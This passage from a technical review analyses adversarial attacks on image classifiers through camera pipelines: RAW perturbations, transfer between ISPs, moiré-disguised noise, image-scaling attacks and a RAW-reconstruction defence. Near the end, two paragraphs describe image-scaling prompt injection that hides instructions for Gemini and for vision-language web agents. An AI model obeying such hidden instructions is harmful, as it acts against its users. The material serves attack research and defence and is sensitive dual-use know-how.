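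The patterns suggest that a good part of the gain came from their spatial structure. With the camera in the model, the perturbations were more regular and easier to see under the same bound, which limits how much each value can change but not how the changes are arranged. Coarse patterns pass through a blurring lens better than fine ones and are also easier for people to notice.

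## Does shared demosaicing carry an attack to another ISP? The 2021 measurements

Phan and colleagues found that some perturbed RAW images fooled the classifier even after passing through an ISP that the attacker had not modelled. This may be because all four ISPs in the experiment demosaic. If two cameras fill in missing colours in the same way, a pattern that gets through this stage on one camera also gets through it on the other. However, the pattern still has to fool the classifier after the second ISP's other processing steps.

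### What the other stages would have to do

The following derivation is this report's own. Suppose that ISPs A and B apply the same linear demosaicing D to a RAW image x, and then different stages, T₁ on A and T₂ on B. The attacker adds a small change d to the RAW image. Because D is linear, D(x + d) = Dx + Dd, so exactly the same change, Dd, reaches T₁ and T₂. For a small d and smooth stages, the finished pictures are then

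T₁(Dx + Dd) ≈ T₁(Dx) + J₁Dd on A,

T₂(Dx + Dd) ≈ T₂(Dx) + J₂Dd on B.

J₁ and J₂ are the Jacobians of T₁ and T₂ at Dx, which are the matrices of derivatives of each output value with respect to each input value. The factor Dd is the same on both cameras, but everything to the left of it can differ.

Let q₁ and q₂ be the gradients of the attacker's loss L with respect to the finished pictures. By the chain rule, the gradients with respect to the RAW values are b₁ = DᵀJ₁ᵀq₁ and b₂ = DᵀJ₂ᵀq₂. An attacker who knows only A and takes a single step of size ε chooses d = −ε · sgn(b₁). On B, this changes the loss by about

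−ε · Σⱼ b₂ⱼ · sgn(b₁ⱼ),

where j runs over the sensor values. An attacker who knew B could have achieved −ε · Σⱼ |b₂ⱼ|. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the possible effect that transfers:

R = Σⱼ b₂ⱼ · sgn(b₁ⱼ) / Σⱼ |b₂ⱼ|.

R is 1 if the two gradients have the same sign at every sensor value, 0 if agreement and disagreement balance, and negative if disagreement outweighs agreement. For example, suppose the gradients at three sensor values are b₁ = (3, −2, 1) and b₂ = (1, −1, −4), which are invented numbers. The signs agree at the first two values, but B's gradient is largest in magnitude at the third, so R = (1 + 1 − 4)/6 = −1/3. The step that helps the attacker on A therefore makes the chosen class less likely on B.

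In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived the corresponding measure for attacks that transfer from one classifier to another. They limited the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of its largest value, so R becomes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. They also found that the size of the target's gradient sets an upper limit on the damage, whatever model the attacker used. An ISP that amplifies faint patterns is therefore more vulnerable to a transferred attack than one that smooths them away.

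For the attack to transfer, enough of the pattern must survive T₂, and what remains must shift the classifier's scores in roughly the same direction as on A. The shift must also be large enough that the correct class no longer scores highest on B.

A perturbation can still point in the wrong direction when both cameras use the same classifier, because the gradients q₁ and q₂ are computed on different pictures. A and B produce different colours and contrast, and a network's gradient can change considerably between similar pictures. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) cites earlier evidence that some perturbations fail to transfer because they sit on sharp peaks of the loss that exist only for the model under attack. A perturbation could likewise sit on a peak that exists only for one ISP.

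Shared demosaicing does help a little. In b₁ and b₂, the factor Dᵀ takes a weighted sum of the derivatives at the pixels around each sensor site, with weights from the demosaicing kernel. With bilinear demosaicing, the sum covers 3×3 pixels, so differences between T₁ and T₂ at the scale of single pixels partly cancel, but differences over larger areas remain.

All of this holds only to first order. Phan and colleagues' attack takes 30 steps because the gradient keeps changing, and they did not compare gradients between ISPs. The formula therefore can't predict their transfer rates, but it does show what to look for in them.

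### Twelve transfer rates

In the untargeted camera attack, the attacker computes a perturbation for one ISP with no condition on what the others do, but still chooses which wrong class the classifier should output. In the table below, rows show the ISP under attack and columns show the ISP that processed the perturbed RAW images. Bold figures are success rates, which count only the chosen class, and the others are transfer rates, which count any wrong class.

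| Attack made for | Myriad 2 | Mali C71 | Bilateral Filter ISP | Demosaicing ISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | **93.5%** | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| Mali C71 | 34.3% | **94.4%** | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Bilateral Filter ISP | 29.8% | 18.9% | **97.3%** | 94.3% |
| Demosaicing ISP | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | **98.2%** |

The twelve transfer rates average about 33 per cent. Without the two rates between the software ISPs, which differ by a single filter, the average is about 26 per cent, so roughly three in four attacks fail on the other ISP even though the sensor, lens, RAW image and classifier are the same.

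Even 26 per cent probably overstates how much of the attack carries over. Phan and colleagues do not report how often the second ISP's picture was classified as the attacker's chosen class, so some of these errors may come from general damage to the picture. Others may come from noise left over from each attack's random starting point. The study has no control with random noise of the same strength, which would have shown how many errors noise alone causes.

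The classifier's ordinary mistakes, however, probably don't inflate the rates. Its accuracy is 76.4 per cent, so it gets almost a quarter of unperturbed images wrong, yet several transfer rates in the targeted camera attack, described below, are exactly 0.0 per cent. That would be practically impossible if the count included images that the classifier gets wrong anyway.

Many attacks changed the classifier's confidence on the second pipeline without making it choose a wrong class. Phan and colleagues also counted the images for which confidence differed by more than 0.15 between the perturbed and the original version. Excluding the two software-to-software cases, the average was about 44 per cent of images. For attacks on the Mali C71 that went through the Demosaicing ISP, it was 44.3 per cent, although only 18.7 per cent of the images were misclassified. In the derivation's terms, much of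 the pattern often reaches the classifier but changes its output too little or in the wrong direction.

The Mali C71 has the lowest transfer rate in each of the other three rows. One published example of an attack on the Myriad 2 may show why. Only the Mali suppressed the perturbation in a black area at the top left of the picture. Similar hardware cannot fully explain the transfer rates. Attacks on the Mali transfer better to the Myriad, which has similar stages, than to the software ISPs, as Phan and colleagues note. But attacks on the Myriad transfer better to both software ISPs than to the Mali.

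### One classifier for four ISPs

Phan and colleagues say only that they fine-tuned the classifier on "a set of ISP output images". They do not say which ISPs the images came from, in what proportions or how many there were. They assume the classifier gets more than 70 per cent of ImageNet images right with every ISP.

If the training set contained pictures from all four ISPs, the classifier may have learned to respond to them in much the same way, which would bring the gradients q₁ and q₂ closer together and raise transfer. If it contained few or no pictures from one ISP, the classifier may be easier to fool on that ISP's pictures, which would make every attack look more transferable to that ISP.

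Comparisons within a column largely avoid the problem of unequal fragility, because all the attacks in a column are tested on the same ISP and classifier. On the Demosaicing ISP, attacks made for the Bilateral Filter ISP caused errors in 94.3 per cent of cases, while attacks made for the Mali caused errors in 18.7 per cent. A classifier that is generally fragile on Demosaicing ISP pictures would have raised both figures.

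Sharing one classifier across the ISPs isolates the effect of the ISP. In practice, two manufacturers will usually have different networks as well as different ISPs, so an attacker would also have to transfer the perturbation to another network, which is known to be difficult.

### The one pair that fits the argument

The two software ISPs are the only pair for which the derivation's premise certainly holds. For them, T₁ is the bilateral filter and T₂ does nothing.

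Attacks transferred much better in one direction than in the other. Attacks made for the Bilateral Filter ISP caused errors on 94.3 per cent of images when the filter was absent. Attacks made for the Demosaicing ISP produced the chosen class in 98.2 per cent of cases on that ISP, but caused errors on only 40.4 per cent of images when the filter was added. Adding one stage therefore stopped more than half of these attacks, even though the two ISPs shared the same demosaicing.

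The filter's effect on patterns of different sizes explains most of this. For changes this faint in a smooth part of the picture, the filter acts almost like a Gaussian blur with a width of one pixel. Such a blur keeps about 93 per cent of the strength of stripes that repeat every 16 pixels, 29 per cent for every 4 pixels, and about 1 per cent for every 2. An attacker whose model includes the filter gains almost nothing from fine stripes and will use coarser patterns, which also reach the classifier when there is no filter. Without the filter in the model, the attacker has no reason to avoid fine patterns, which the filter then removes.

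These percentages illustrate the mechanism but cannot predict the transfer rates. Shrinking all pictures to 224×224 pixels before classification also affects fine patterns, by an amount that depends on the resizing method. Because the comparison is between two columns, the fine-tuning may also have contributed, though it seems unlikely to account for a gap of 54 points.

Modelling the ISP with the most smoothing does not always make an attack transfer best. The Myriad and Mali chips both contain several filters, so attacks that survive them would be expected to work well on the almost unfiltered Demosaicing ISP, but the transfer rates are only 39.7 per cent from the Myriad and 18.7 per cent from the Mali.

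The chips also apply steps that the software ISPs lack, such as local tone mapping, and these can amplify a perturbation. An attack may depend on the chip brightening a dark area, which strengthens the pattern there. The same change to the RAW values could be too faint to matter in the Demosaicing ISP's picture. Colour correction and tone mapping also alter the network's input in the unperturbed parts of the picture, which changes the direction a perturbation must take to affect the network's output.

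Smoothing still weakened attacks from both chips. Their transfer rates were lower on the Bilateral Filter ISP than on the Demosaicing ISP, by 8.4 points for the Myriad and 4.2 for the Mali. In the other direction, including the bilateral filter in the attack raised transfer to the Myriad from 25.2 to 29.8 per cent but lowered transfer to the Mali from 23.3 to 18.9 per cent.

### What the chips do before they demosaic

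For the other ten transfer rates, at least one of the two ISPs is a chip, and the derivation's premise that D receives the attacker's change d directly fails, because both chips process the RAW image before they demosaic it. If P₁ is everything that chip A does before demosaicing, and K₁ is the Jacobian of P₁, the change that enters chip A's demosaicing stage is K₁d. On chip B it is K₂d, where K₂ is the Jacobian of that chip's earlier processing. Even if both chips used identical demosaicing D, the outputs of that stage would be DK₁d and DK₂d, which can be quite different.

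According to the supplement by Phan and colleagues, these earlier steps on the Myriad 2 include lens shading correction. This brightens the edges of the frame, so it amplifies a perturbation near a corner more than the same perturbation in the middle.

The Mali C71 corrects shading too, as well as colour fringes from the lens. Its early round of tone mapping is a particular problem for the shared-stage argument, because identical changes to RAW values in shadow and in sunlight differ in size by the time they reach demosaicing. The Myriad applies tone mapping later.

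The vision processor that Texas Instruments documents uses the same order as the two chips, with noise filtering and dynamic-range control before demosaicing. A manufacturer can bypass the noise filter in applications that don't need a better-looking picture, so two products with this ISP could send different versions of the same perturbation to the same demosaicing circuit.

The demosaicing may also differ. The supplement names the stage but not the algorithm either chip uses. If a chip's method adapts to edges, no single matrix D describes it.

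It is therefore hard to attribute the average transfer rate of 26 per cent to demosaicing. The pipelines also share the sensor, the original RAW image, the final resizing and the classifier, and any of these could help an attack transfer. Isolating the effect of demosaicing would require varying only that step, for example by merging each 2×2 block of the mosaic into one colour pixel instead of interpolating. None of the four ISPs merges blocks in this way.

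### A perturbation for one ISP only

The targeted camera attack tests the shared-stage argument from the opposite side. The attacker wants to fool one pipeline f while every other pipeline fᵢ gives the same output as before, with the same classifier behind all of them. Phan and colleagues write this as a constrained problem:

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and fᵢ(x + δ) = fᵢ(x) for every other ISP i.

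The constraint is strict because it fixes the probabilities of all 1,000 classes, not just the top one. Phan and colleagues warn that the problem may have only solutions that barely fool the attacked pipeline.

Counting equations suggests there is more room than this. The probabilities of 1,000 classes add up to 1, so each protected ISP contributes 999 independent equations, and three contribute 2,997. The attacker can adjust about 2.3 million sensor values, and even after resizing, the classifier's input has 150,528 values. For small changes, the equations therefore rule out only a small fraction of the possible directions, and the attacker needs to find one of the remaining directions that fools f.

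Bilinear demosaicing preserves this freedom because it keeps every original reading at its own site. Any attack on A would also affect B if the gradients b₁ and b₂ were parallel, as they would be if the ISPs were identical, but sharing D alone does not make them parallel.

In practice, Phan and colleagues replace the strict constraint with a penalty and minimise

L(f(x + δ), t) + Σᵢ λᵢ · L(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x)),

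with every weight λᵢ set to 1. L is again the cross-entropy. In the penalty it compares two sets of probabilities p and p′, before and after the perturbation, and equals −Σₖ pₖ log p′ₖ. For a fixed p this is smallest when p′ = p, so the penalty pulls each protected pipeline back towards its original output.

The attacker uses a local proxy in place of each ISP that has no usable derivatives. Each of the 30 rounds then consists of two updates:

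δ ← δ − α · sgn(∇_δ L(f(x + δ), t)),

δ ← δ − α · sgn(∇_δ Σᵢ λᵢ · L(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x))).

Phan and colleagues found that alternating in this way worked better than one step on the summed loss. A likely reason is that each step uses only the sign of the gradient. In a single step on the sum, the term with the larger gradient at a sensor value alone sets the direction there. With two steps, each term moves the value by α, so the value moves by 2α if the terms agree and stays roughly where it was if they disagree. The perturbation therefore grows mainly where it both fools one pipeline and keeps the others steady.

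It is unclear how much the alternation helped, because Phan and colleagues reported the same success and transfer rates for the single-step version in their preprint as they did in the published paper.

In the table below, the targeted success rate is the share of images for which the attacked pipeline outputs the chosen class and every other pipeline keeps its original class with a confidence change of less than 0.15.

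| Attack made for | Success rate | Transfer to Myriad 2 | Transfer to Mali C71 | Transfer to other software ISPs | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 92.2% | – | 4.3% | 0.0% | 87.6% |
| Mali C71 | 93.8% | 4.8% | – | 0.0% | 88.9% |
| Bilateral Filter ISP | 97.3% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 91.4% |
| Demosaicing ISP | 98.2% | 4.8% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 92.1% |

The extra condition barely reduced the attack's success rate. Compared with the untargeted attack, the rate fell by 1.3 points on the Myriad and 0.6 points on the Mali, and it did not change on the software ISPs. Transfer to the software ISPs fell to zero. The 4 to 5 per cent transfer that remained on the chips probably reflects errors in the proxies, since the attacker can calculate the software ISPs' gradients exactly but has to approximate those of the chips.

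The side effects also seem to occur on the same images. In attacks on the Demosaicing ISP, the confidence changed by more than 0.15 for 7.0 per cent of images on the Myriad and 5.1 per cent on the Mali. These would total 12.1 per cent if the two groups didn't overlap, but the targeted success rate is only 6.1 points below the success rate, so most of the images affected on the Mali must also have been affected on the Myriad. Perhaps the classifier was already unsure about them.

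Untargeted attacks on the Bilateral Filter ISP transferred to the Demosaicing ISP, the other software ISP, in 94.3 per cent of cases, but targeted attacks transferred in 0.0 per cent. The drop is surprising because a coarse pattern that survives the filter should also be present without it. One possibility is that the attacker adds a fine pattern that offsets the coarse one's effect on the classifier. Without the filter, both patterns reach the classifier and their effects cancel. The filter removes the fine pattern, leaving the coarse one to cause a misclassification. An attack that survives a smoothing stage is therefore likely to work without that stage, unless the attacker designs it not to.

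Phan and colleagues' pictures support the idea that much of the pattern passes through every ISP. After subtracting the unperturbed output, they saw similar large-scale structures in all four results, but only the attacked pipeline's output fooled the classifier. In one example, the classifier labelled the Myriad's picture of a Japanese spaniel a missile with 95 per cent confidence, but correctly identified the dog in the other three pictures with 89 to 95 per cent confidence.

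Other researchers also read the 2021 study as being about differences between cameras. Kühr and colleagues list its attack as camera-specific. *All You Need is RAW* (2021), a paper on using camera pipelines as a defence, attributes the attack's success to slight differences in ISPs and optics.

The targeted results do not measure how often an ordinary attack transfers, because the attacker worked to prevent transfer. They also cover only the ISPs in the calculation. An attacker who protects three known ISPs has no guarantee about a fourth, and Phan and colleagues did not test one. An attacker who wants transfer could instead use the chosen class t in every term of the loss, so that the optimiser searches for a perturbation that works through all the ISPs at once. The 2021 study reports no such attack.

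### Changing the lens and keeping the ISP

When Phan and colleagues changed only the lens, untargeted attacks transferred in 41.4 and 34.3 per cent of cases. These rates are not much higher than the 26 per cent average between ISPs, considering that every processing stage was the same. The comparison is rough, because the lens attacks changed the image on the monitor instead of the RAW data and had a larger perturbation bound. Still, sharing one stage by itself is unlikely to help an attacker more than sharing the entire ISP.

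The two lenses differ in focal length as well as sharpness. According to the supplement by Phan and colleagues, the Fujinon's is 12.5 mm and the triplet's is 25 mm. From the same distance, the triplet projects the monitor about twice as large onto the sensor, so each element of the pattern covers about twice as many pixels in each direction. The supplement does not mention moving the camera to compensate. Some of the loss in transfer could therefore come from a change of scale, which would alter how the pattern falls on the colour mosaic even if the lenses were equally sharp.

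With the targeted version of the attack, the transfer rates fell to 4.5 per cent from the Fujinon to the triplet and 5.2 per cent from the triplet to the Fujinon. The success rates were 90.7 and 91.5 per cent, and the targeted success rates were 82.6 and 83.9 per cent. Separating the lenses lowered the success rate by 6.0 points for the Fujinon and 4.4 for the triplet, more than separating the ISPs had. This may be because the lenses affect a pattern in more similar ways than the ISPs do, or because it is harder to build an accurate proxy for the whole path from monitor to picture.

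The perturbations for each lens had a distinctive texture. Phan and colleagues think that the attack uses details of a size that one lens transmits well and the other does not. This is plausible, since every lens weakens fine detail by a different amount, but they did not test it. One test would be to remove those details from the perturbation and measure the success rate again. An attacker who moves from one camera model to another usually faces both a new lens and a new ISP, and the 2021 measurements did not cover that combination.

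## Attacks that simulate sampling, demosaicing and resizing, 2021 and 2022

Phan and colleagues trained a separate proxy for each chip they attacked. An attacker might avoid that work by relying on steps common to almost every camera system, such as sampling the scene through colour filters, demosaicing, and shrinking the picture for a network. Two attacks partly take this approach. One hides a perturbation among the stripes that appear in photographs of screens, and the other alters an image so that its content changes when software shrinks it. Success rates of up to 100 per cent have been reported for both, but each on a single pipeline.

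### How a screen and a sensor produce stripes

Photographs of screens often show broad coloured bands, called moiré, that aren't visible on the screen itself. The screen is a regular grid of pixels, each made of a red, a green and a blue stripe, and the camera's sensor is also a regular grid. When two grids of slightly different spacing overlap, they drift in and out of alignment, which produces bands much wider than the spacing of either grid.

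Suppose that each screen pixel covers 2.1 sensor pixels. The red stripes then repeat 1/2.1 ≈ 0.476 times per sensor pixel. In a Bayer mosaic, the red filters in a row are 2 pixels apart, so they sample the stripes 0.5 times per sensor pixel. The beat frequency is the difference:

1/2 − 1/2.1 ≈ 0.024 cycles per sensor pixel, or one band every 42 pixels.

Those 42 pixels contain 21 red filters but only 20 red stripes. If one filter lies at the centre of a stripe, the next one along lies slightly off centre, the tenth one along falls in the gap between two stripes, and the twenty-first is back at a centre. The red values therefore go from bright to dark and back to bright. Blue shows bands of the same width, shifted by 7 pixels. There are twice as many green filters as red or blue ones, and over two neighbouring rows they occupy every column. They are dense enough to record the stripes as fine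 texture, so the broad bands appear only in red and blue and look coloured.

The bands depend heavily on the camera's position. If it moves closer, so that each screen pixel covers 2.2 sensor pixels, they shrink from 42 pixels to 22. A sensor with a different pixel spacing changes them in the same way. All Bayer cameras can produce moiré, but two of them will rarely produce the same pattern from the same screen. The moiré is already in the RAW image, before the ISP runs, although demosaicing can make it worse.

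### A perturbation disguised as moiré

Niu, Guo and Wang (2021), in *Moiré Attack (MA)*, simulate the photographing of a screen in six steps:

1. Resize the image to fit the simulated screen.
2. Replace each pixel with a 3×3 block whose columns are red, green and blue. This also darkens the image.
3. Rotate the result by a random angle of up to 45 degrees either way, and add lens distortion.
4. Sample it through a Bayer mosaic.
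5. Add a perturbation δ to the mosaic, with no value changing by more than ε on the 0–255 scale.
6. Apply bilinear demosaicing, then the standard denoising function of OpenCV, an image-processing library.

Earlier simulations of moiré added random noise in the fifth step to represent sensor noise. Niu and colleagues instead compute this noise from the classifier's gradient. Their attack is therefore a RAW perturbation, much like that of Phan and colleagues. The moiré disguises it, because people expect stripes in a photo of a screen and are unlikely to suspect an attack.

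It is less clear whether the attack takes demosaicing into account. The main text describes the whole simulation as differentiable, with δ optimised through it. In the appendix's pseudocode, however, the classifier receives the mosaic at every iteration, and demosaicing and denoising are applied only once, after the last iteration. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the noise survived demosaicing without having been optimised to do so.

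The test used 5,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly. With ε = 2, the attack made the network choose a wrong class every time. When the target class was "hen", the attack succeeded in 87.6 per cent of cases at ε = 2 and 97.0 per cent at ε = 4. Rotating the images without adding moiré caused errors in 12.2 per cent of cases, and rotating and darkening them in 16.3 per cent. Niu and colleagues did not report how often moiré without the optimised noise fools the network. The "hen" results show that the noise has an effect, since moiré stripes alone would hardly make the network classify thousands of different images as hens, but the stripes could account for much of the untargeted success.

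This matters most for the transfer between networks. Images made for Inception v3 at ε = 4 caused errors in five other networks 92.7 to 98.2 per cent of the time, compared with 17.3 to 23.3 per cent for perturbations from the basic iterative method. Either the noise transfers unusually well, or all five networks have trouble with dark, rotated, striped pictures. Counting how often the other networks also classified the images as "hen" would help distinguish these explanations, but Niu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks on those networks.

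Their tests with JPEG compression roughly separate the two effects. In one variant, they simulated the moiré as before but added the noise after demosaicing, using the basic iterative method. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks.

| Attack | No compression | JPEG quality 40 | JPEG quality 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method, no moiré | 98.9% | 43.1% | 28.6% |
| Moiré, noise added after demosaicing | 99.8% | 90.2% | 85.7% |
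| Moiré, noise added before demosaicing | 100.0% | 94.9% | 93.8% |

At JPEG quality 20, simulating the moiré that sampling produces raised the success rate by 57 points, and moving the noise to before demosaicing raised it by another 8. The second gain may have occurred because interpolation spreads each altered reading over its neighbours, creating a coarser pattern that JPEG preserves better.

The attack also remained effective against four networks built to remove moiré, with success rates of at least 97.4 per cent at ε = 4. It did worst against median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood and is the defence most like an ISP's denoiser. With a 2×2 window, the attack's success rate fell to 84.8 per cent, lower than the basic iterative method's 91.8 per cent.

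Niu and colleagues did not test the optimised perturbation on a real camera. They photographed four kinds of display from several angles with a Google Pixel 4, a Sony camera and a Huawei phone, but the displays showed ordinary images. They published examples of both correct and incorrect classifications without giving an error rate. They concede that sensor noise is hard to control and that a targeted attack may be difficult in practice. An attacker would have to write to the RAW data to produce the noise they computed. Their experiments with the perturbation all used the same simulated pipeline, so they measure transfer between networks, not between ISPs.

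Research on tracing leaks provides better evidence that a pattern on a screen can control moiré in many cameras. *mID* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2021) puts identifying patterns on a screen so that the moiré in a photo reveals the photo's source. It reports that the type of camera and display had little influence. A decoder that looks for a known kind of mark can tolerate changes in colour and scale that would probably spoil a faint adversarial pattern, so this result is stronger evidence for the shared sampling mechanism than for an attack on classifiers.

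### Why shrinking a picture reads only some of its pixels

Classifiers usually take images of a fixed size, such as 299×299 pixels, so software has to shrink the camera's picture first. Many resizing programs calculate each new pixel from a few old ones near the corresponding position and skip the rest. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, express this with two numbers. The scaling ratio β is the old width divided by the new width. The kernel width σ is the number of neighbouring pixels that the program combines in each direction. If both are the same horizontally and vertically, the share r of pixels that affect the result is at most

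r ≤ σ²/β².

For bilinear resizing without anti-aliasing, the kernel width σ is 2. Shrinking a 2000×2000 picture to 299×299 gives a scaling ratio β of about 6.7, so about 9 per cent of the pixels determine the network's input. An attacker can put a different picture into those pixels and leave the rest unchanged. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) showed that such image-scaling attacks also work on commercial image services that hide their resizing settings, including those of Microsoft Azure and Baidu.

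For a digital image, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ to the source image S that makes its shrunken version match a chosen picture T:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε.

This problem is comparatively easy because common resizing methods are linear. Quiring and colleagues write them as L(S + Δ)R, where the matrices L and R depend only on the image sizes and the resizing method. The attacker doesn't need the classifier's gradient or any other knowledge of it, because if T is a clear picture of a dog, any competent classifier should label it a dog.

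### Hiding the picture in a RAW file

*Adversarial RAW* (2022) applies this attack before the ISP instead of after it. The attacker changes the sensor readings by δ so that the ISP's picture, h(x + δ), looks normal at full size but its resized version, scale(h(x + δ)), resembles T. A weight c in the objective balances these aims.

Demosaicing makes this harder because each pixel's colour depends on several sensor readings. With the bilinear kernels, it depends on nine readings at a red or blue site and five at a green site. If resizing keeps every fourth pixel in each direction, a digital attack has to change one pixel in 16, but a RAW attack may have to change five or nine readings in 16 to control the same pixels fully. If resizing keeps every tenth pixel, the RAW attack's share falls to between 5 and 9 per cent. Hiding a picture in RAW data should therefore require a larger scaling ratio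 than hiding it in a finished image.

If the ISP is differentiable, the attacker passes the gradient of the mismatch back through the resizing step and the ISP to the sensor readings. For an ISP without gradients, *Adversarial RAW* uses an ISP proxy, as Phan and colleagues did. Attacks computed on the proxy all succeeded when run through the real target, a software ISP called OpenISP.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental platform for image-scaling attack against ISP processes*, built a teaching platform around the same attack and also reported a success rate of 100 per cent. They measured visibility by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which was above 25 decibels for both the RAW data and the finished pictures, meaning a root-mean-square change below about 14 on a scale of 0 to 255. Phan and colleagues allowed no reading to change by more than about 8 on that scale, so the two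 attacks may differ considerably in strength.

The hidden picture also makes the attack more tolerant of an imperfect proxy. In Phan and colleagues' attack, the perturbation could stop working when the proxy wrongly predicted how the chip responded to a small change. A similar error here would give the hidden dog slightly wrong colours or some noise, and a classifier would probably still recognise it. The 100 per cent result is therefore weak evidence that the proxy's gradients were accurate.

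*Adversarial RAW* reports success rates by resizing method and by c, but not by scaling factor, whose effect is known mainly from digital images. Quiring and colleagues asked 36 people to name what they saw in attacked images made for OpenCV and for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Most of the attacks went unnoticed at scaling factors above 5, but the hidden picture was visible more often at smaller factors.

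This attack relies on resizing, a shared step that usually happens after the ISP. Each attack targeted one ISP, and there is evidence only that the hidden picture survived that one, though it might well survive others. A different colour matrix or tone curve would change how the hidden picture looks but not its subject. Defective-pixel correction is more likely to damage it, because it removes isolated readings that differ sharply from their neighbours. Strong denoising could have a similar effect.

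The second camera would also have to deliver a picture of the same size, with the same cropping, to software with the same target size. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, tested the effect of target size with digital images. He embedded 1,000 pictures so that they would appear when the images containing them were resized to 299×299 pixels, the input size of Inception v3. Inception recognised the embedded picture 86.6 per cent of the time, about as often as it recognises an ordinary one. VGG16, which takes 224×224 images, never recognised the embedded picture.

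VGG16's accuracy on the visible picture still fell from 71.3 to 34.3 per cent, because stray pixels of the embedded picture ended up in its input. If Lohn had counted every wrong class as a transferred attack, as Phan and colleagues did, he would have found substantial transfer, even though the embedded picture itself had not reached the network.

### Anti-aliased resizing as a countermeasure

Anti-aliasing blurs a picture before or while a program shrinks it, so that every old pixel contributes to the new ones. When Lohn repeated his test with TensorFlow's anti-aliasing switched on, Inception recognised the embedded picture in 0.3 per cent of cases and the visible one in 82.1 per cent. Anti-aliasing lowered accuracy on clean images by about 2 percentage points and made resizing much slower for large images.

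Lohn designed his attacks for resizing without anti-aliasing, so his test does not show what an attacker who expects anti-aliasing could do. Quiring and colleagues computed new attacks for each library. OpenCV and TensorFlow keep σ fixed for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing, whereas Pillow increases it in proportion to β for bilinear and bicubic resizing. Attacks on Pillow still produced the desired class in most cases, with a success rate of 87 per cent for bilinear resizing. But the attacker had to change so many pixels that the participants always noticed the hidden picture.

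Anti-aliasing therefore protects mainly by making the attack visible, which helps little when no person views the image. A car's camera feeds a network directly, so an attacker who can write to its RAW data has little reason to hide the second picture from a human. Quiring and colleagues' own defence works without a viewer. It finds the pixels that the resizing program will read and replaces each with the median of the window around it, leaving out other pixels that the program reads. To control that median, an attacker has to change about half the pixels in the window.

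*Adversarial RAW* tests filtering as a defence but not anti-aliased resizing, so the effect of anti-aliasing on an attack through an ISP has to be inferred from these digital experiments. Demosaicing already spreads the hidden picture over neighbouring pixels, and anti-aliasing averages over still more of them, which should make the picture harder to hide.

Another option is to detect the attack, which Lohn considered trivial because the altered pixels form a regular grid that stands out in a frequency analysis. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) found that frequency analysis works best against ordinary attacks but fails against an attacker who prepares for it, while methods that compare pixels directly still work.

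Software libraries also implement bilinear and bicubic resizing with different alignment and anti-aliasing. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits used image scaling to hide instructions from users of Google's Gemini and other AI products. Because libraries differ, the company first had to send test patterns to each product to identify its resizing method, which an attacker who cannot query the target would have to guess.

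Anti-aliasing removes fine patterns, but an attacker can also use coarse ones. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, generated images containing text that vision-language models could not read at 512×512 pixels but could read after strong downscaling. General-purpose image transformations gave little protection. A detector that checks whether an image keeps its meaning across sizes did better, reducing the attack's success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 per cent, and from 42.5 to 15.0 per cent when the attacker adapted to it. These were digital images that no camera had processed.

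Classifiers also discard samples internally, because many of their layers keep only every second value in each direction. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba suspected that ordinary adversarial perturbations exploit this (*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, 2022). They added blurring before such layers and changed other layers that cause aliasing. The modified networks resisted weak attacks better without training on adversarial images. The tests used small digital images, but they point to a weakness that remains after anti-aliased resizing. A perturbation could exploit it through any ISP that preserves the relevant pattern.

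## The camera pipeline as a defence, 2021 and 2022

Anti-aliasing and median filters protect a network by processing the image once more before the network receives it. *All You Need is RAW*, by Yuxuan Zhang, Bo Dong and Felix Heide, uses a whole camera pipeline for the same purpose. The defence converts a suspect RGB image back into a RAW image and then processes it into RGB again. This made most of the perturbations in the paper's tests ineffective.

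Heide also co-wrote the 2021 paper on attacking ISP chips, which includes a result that seems to contradict this. Phan and colleagues fooled a classifier that had been trained to resist attacks, because a lens and an ISP had made the perturbation larger. Differences in what each attacker knew about the pipeline explain much of the apparent conflict.

### From RGB to RAW and back

The defence has three parts. F is a small convolutional network that estimates a RAW image from an RGB image. G is a larger network that turns RAW images into RGB images, in other words a learned ISP. S is a conventional software ISP that demosaics, balances the colours, adjusts white balance, raises local contrast and applies a tone curve. For an incoming image I′, the classifier receives the weighted average

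ω · G(F(I′)) + (1 − ω) · S(F(I′)), with ω = 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues found that G suppresses adversarial patterns better, while S preserves fine detail. They also included S because it has no usable derivatives, which is meant to hinder an attacker who knows about the defence.

They trained F and G separately on 20,000 pairs of RAW and RGB images from a Huawei phone and a Canon camera. For an RGB image I with the captured RAW image W, the loss for F is

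‖F(I) − W‖₂ + ‖F(I + αn) − W‖₂,

where n is Gaussian noise and α a random number between 0 and 1. The second term teaches F to produce the same clean RAW image when the input is slightly disturbed. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, but the paper does not give the scale. On a scale of 0 to 255, this would be weaker than the attacks in the tests, which change values by 2 or 4. On a scale of 0 to 1, it would bury the picture.

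Neither network needs adversarial images or a particular classifier. This is the main practical advantage over adversarial training, which trains the classifier on perturbed images and must be repeated for each new classifier.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the defence works because RAW images have statistical properties, such as sensor noise and traces of the lens, that ISPs remove. F has learned to produce images with these properties, and an adversarial pattern does not fit them. The loss of colour values in a mosaic probably matters less, because F's RAW image has twice the resolution of the RGB image. If that means twice in each direction, every RGB pixel gets a full Bayer block of four readings, enough to store its three colour values.

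### Results against attackers who ignore the defence

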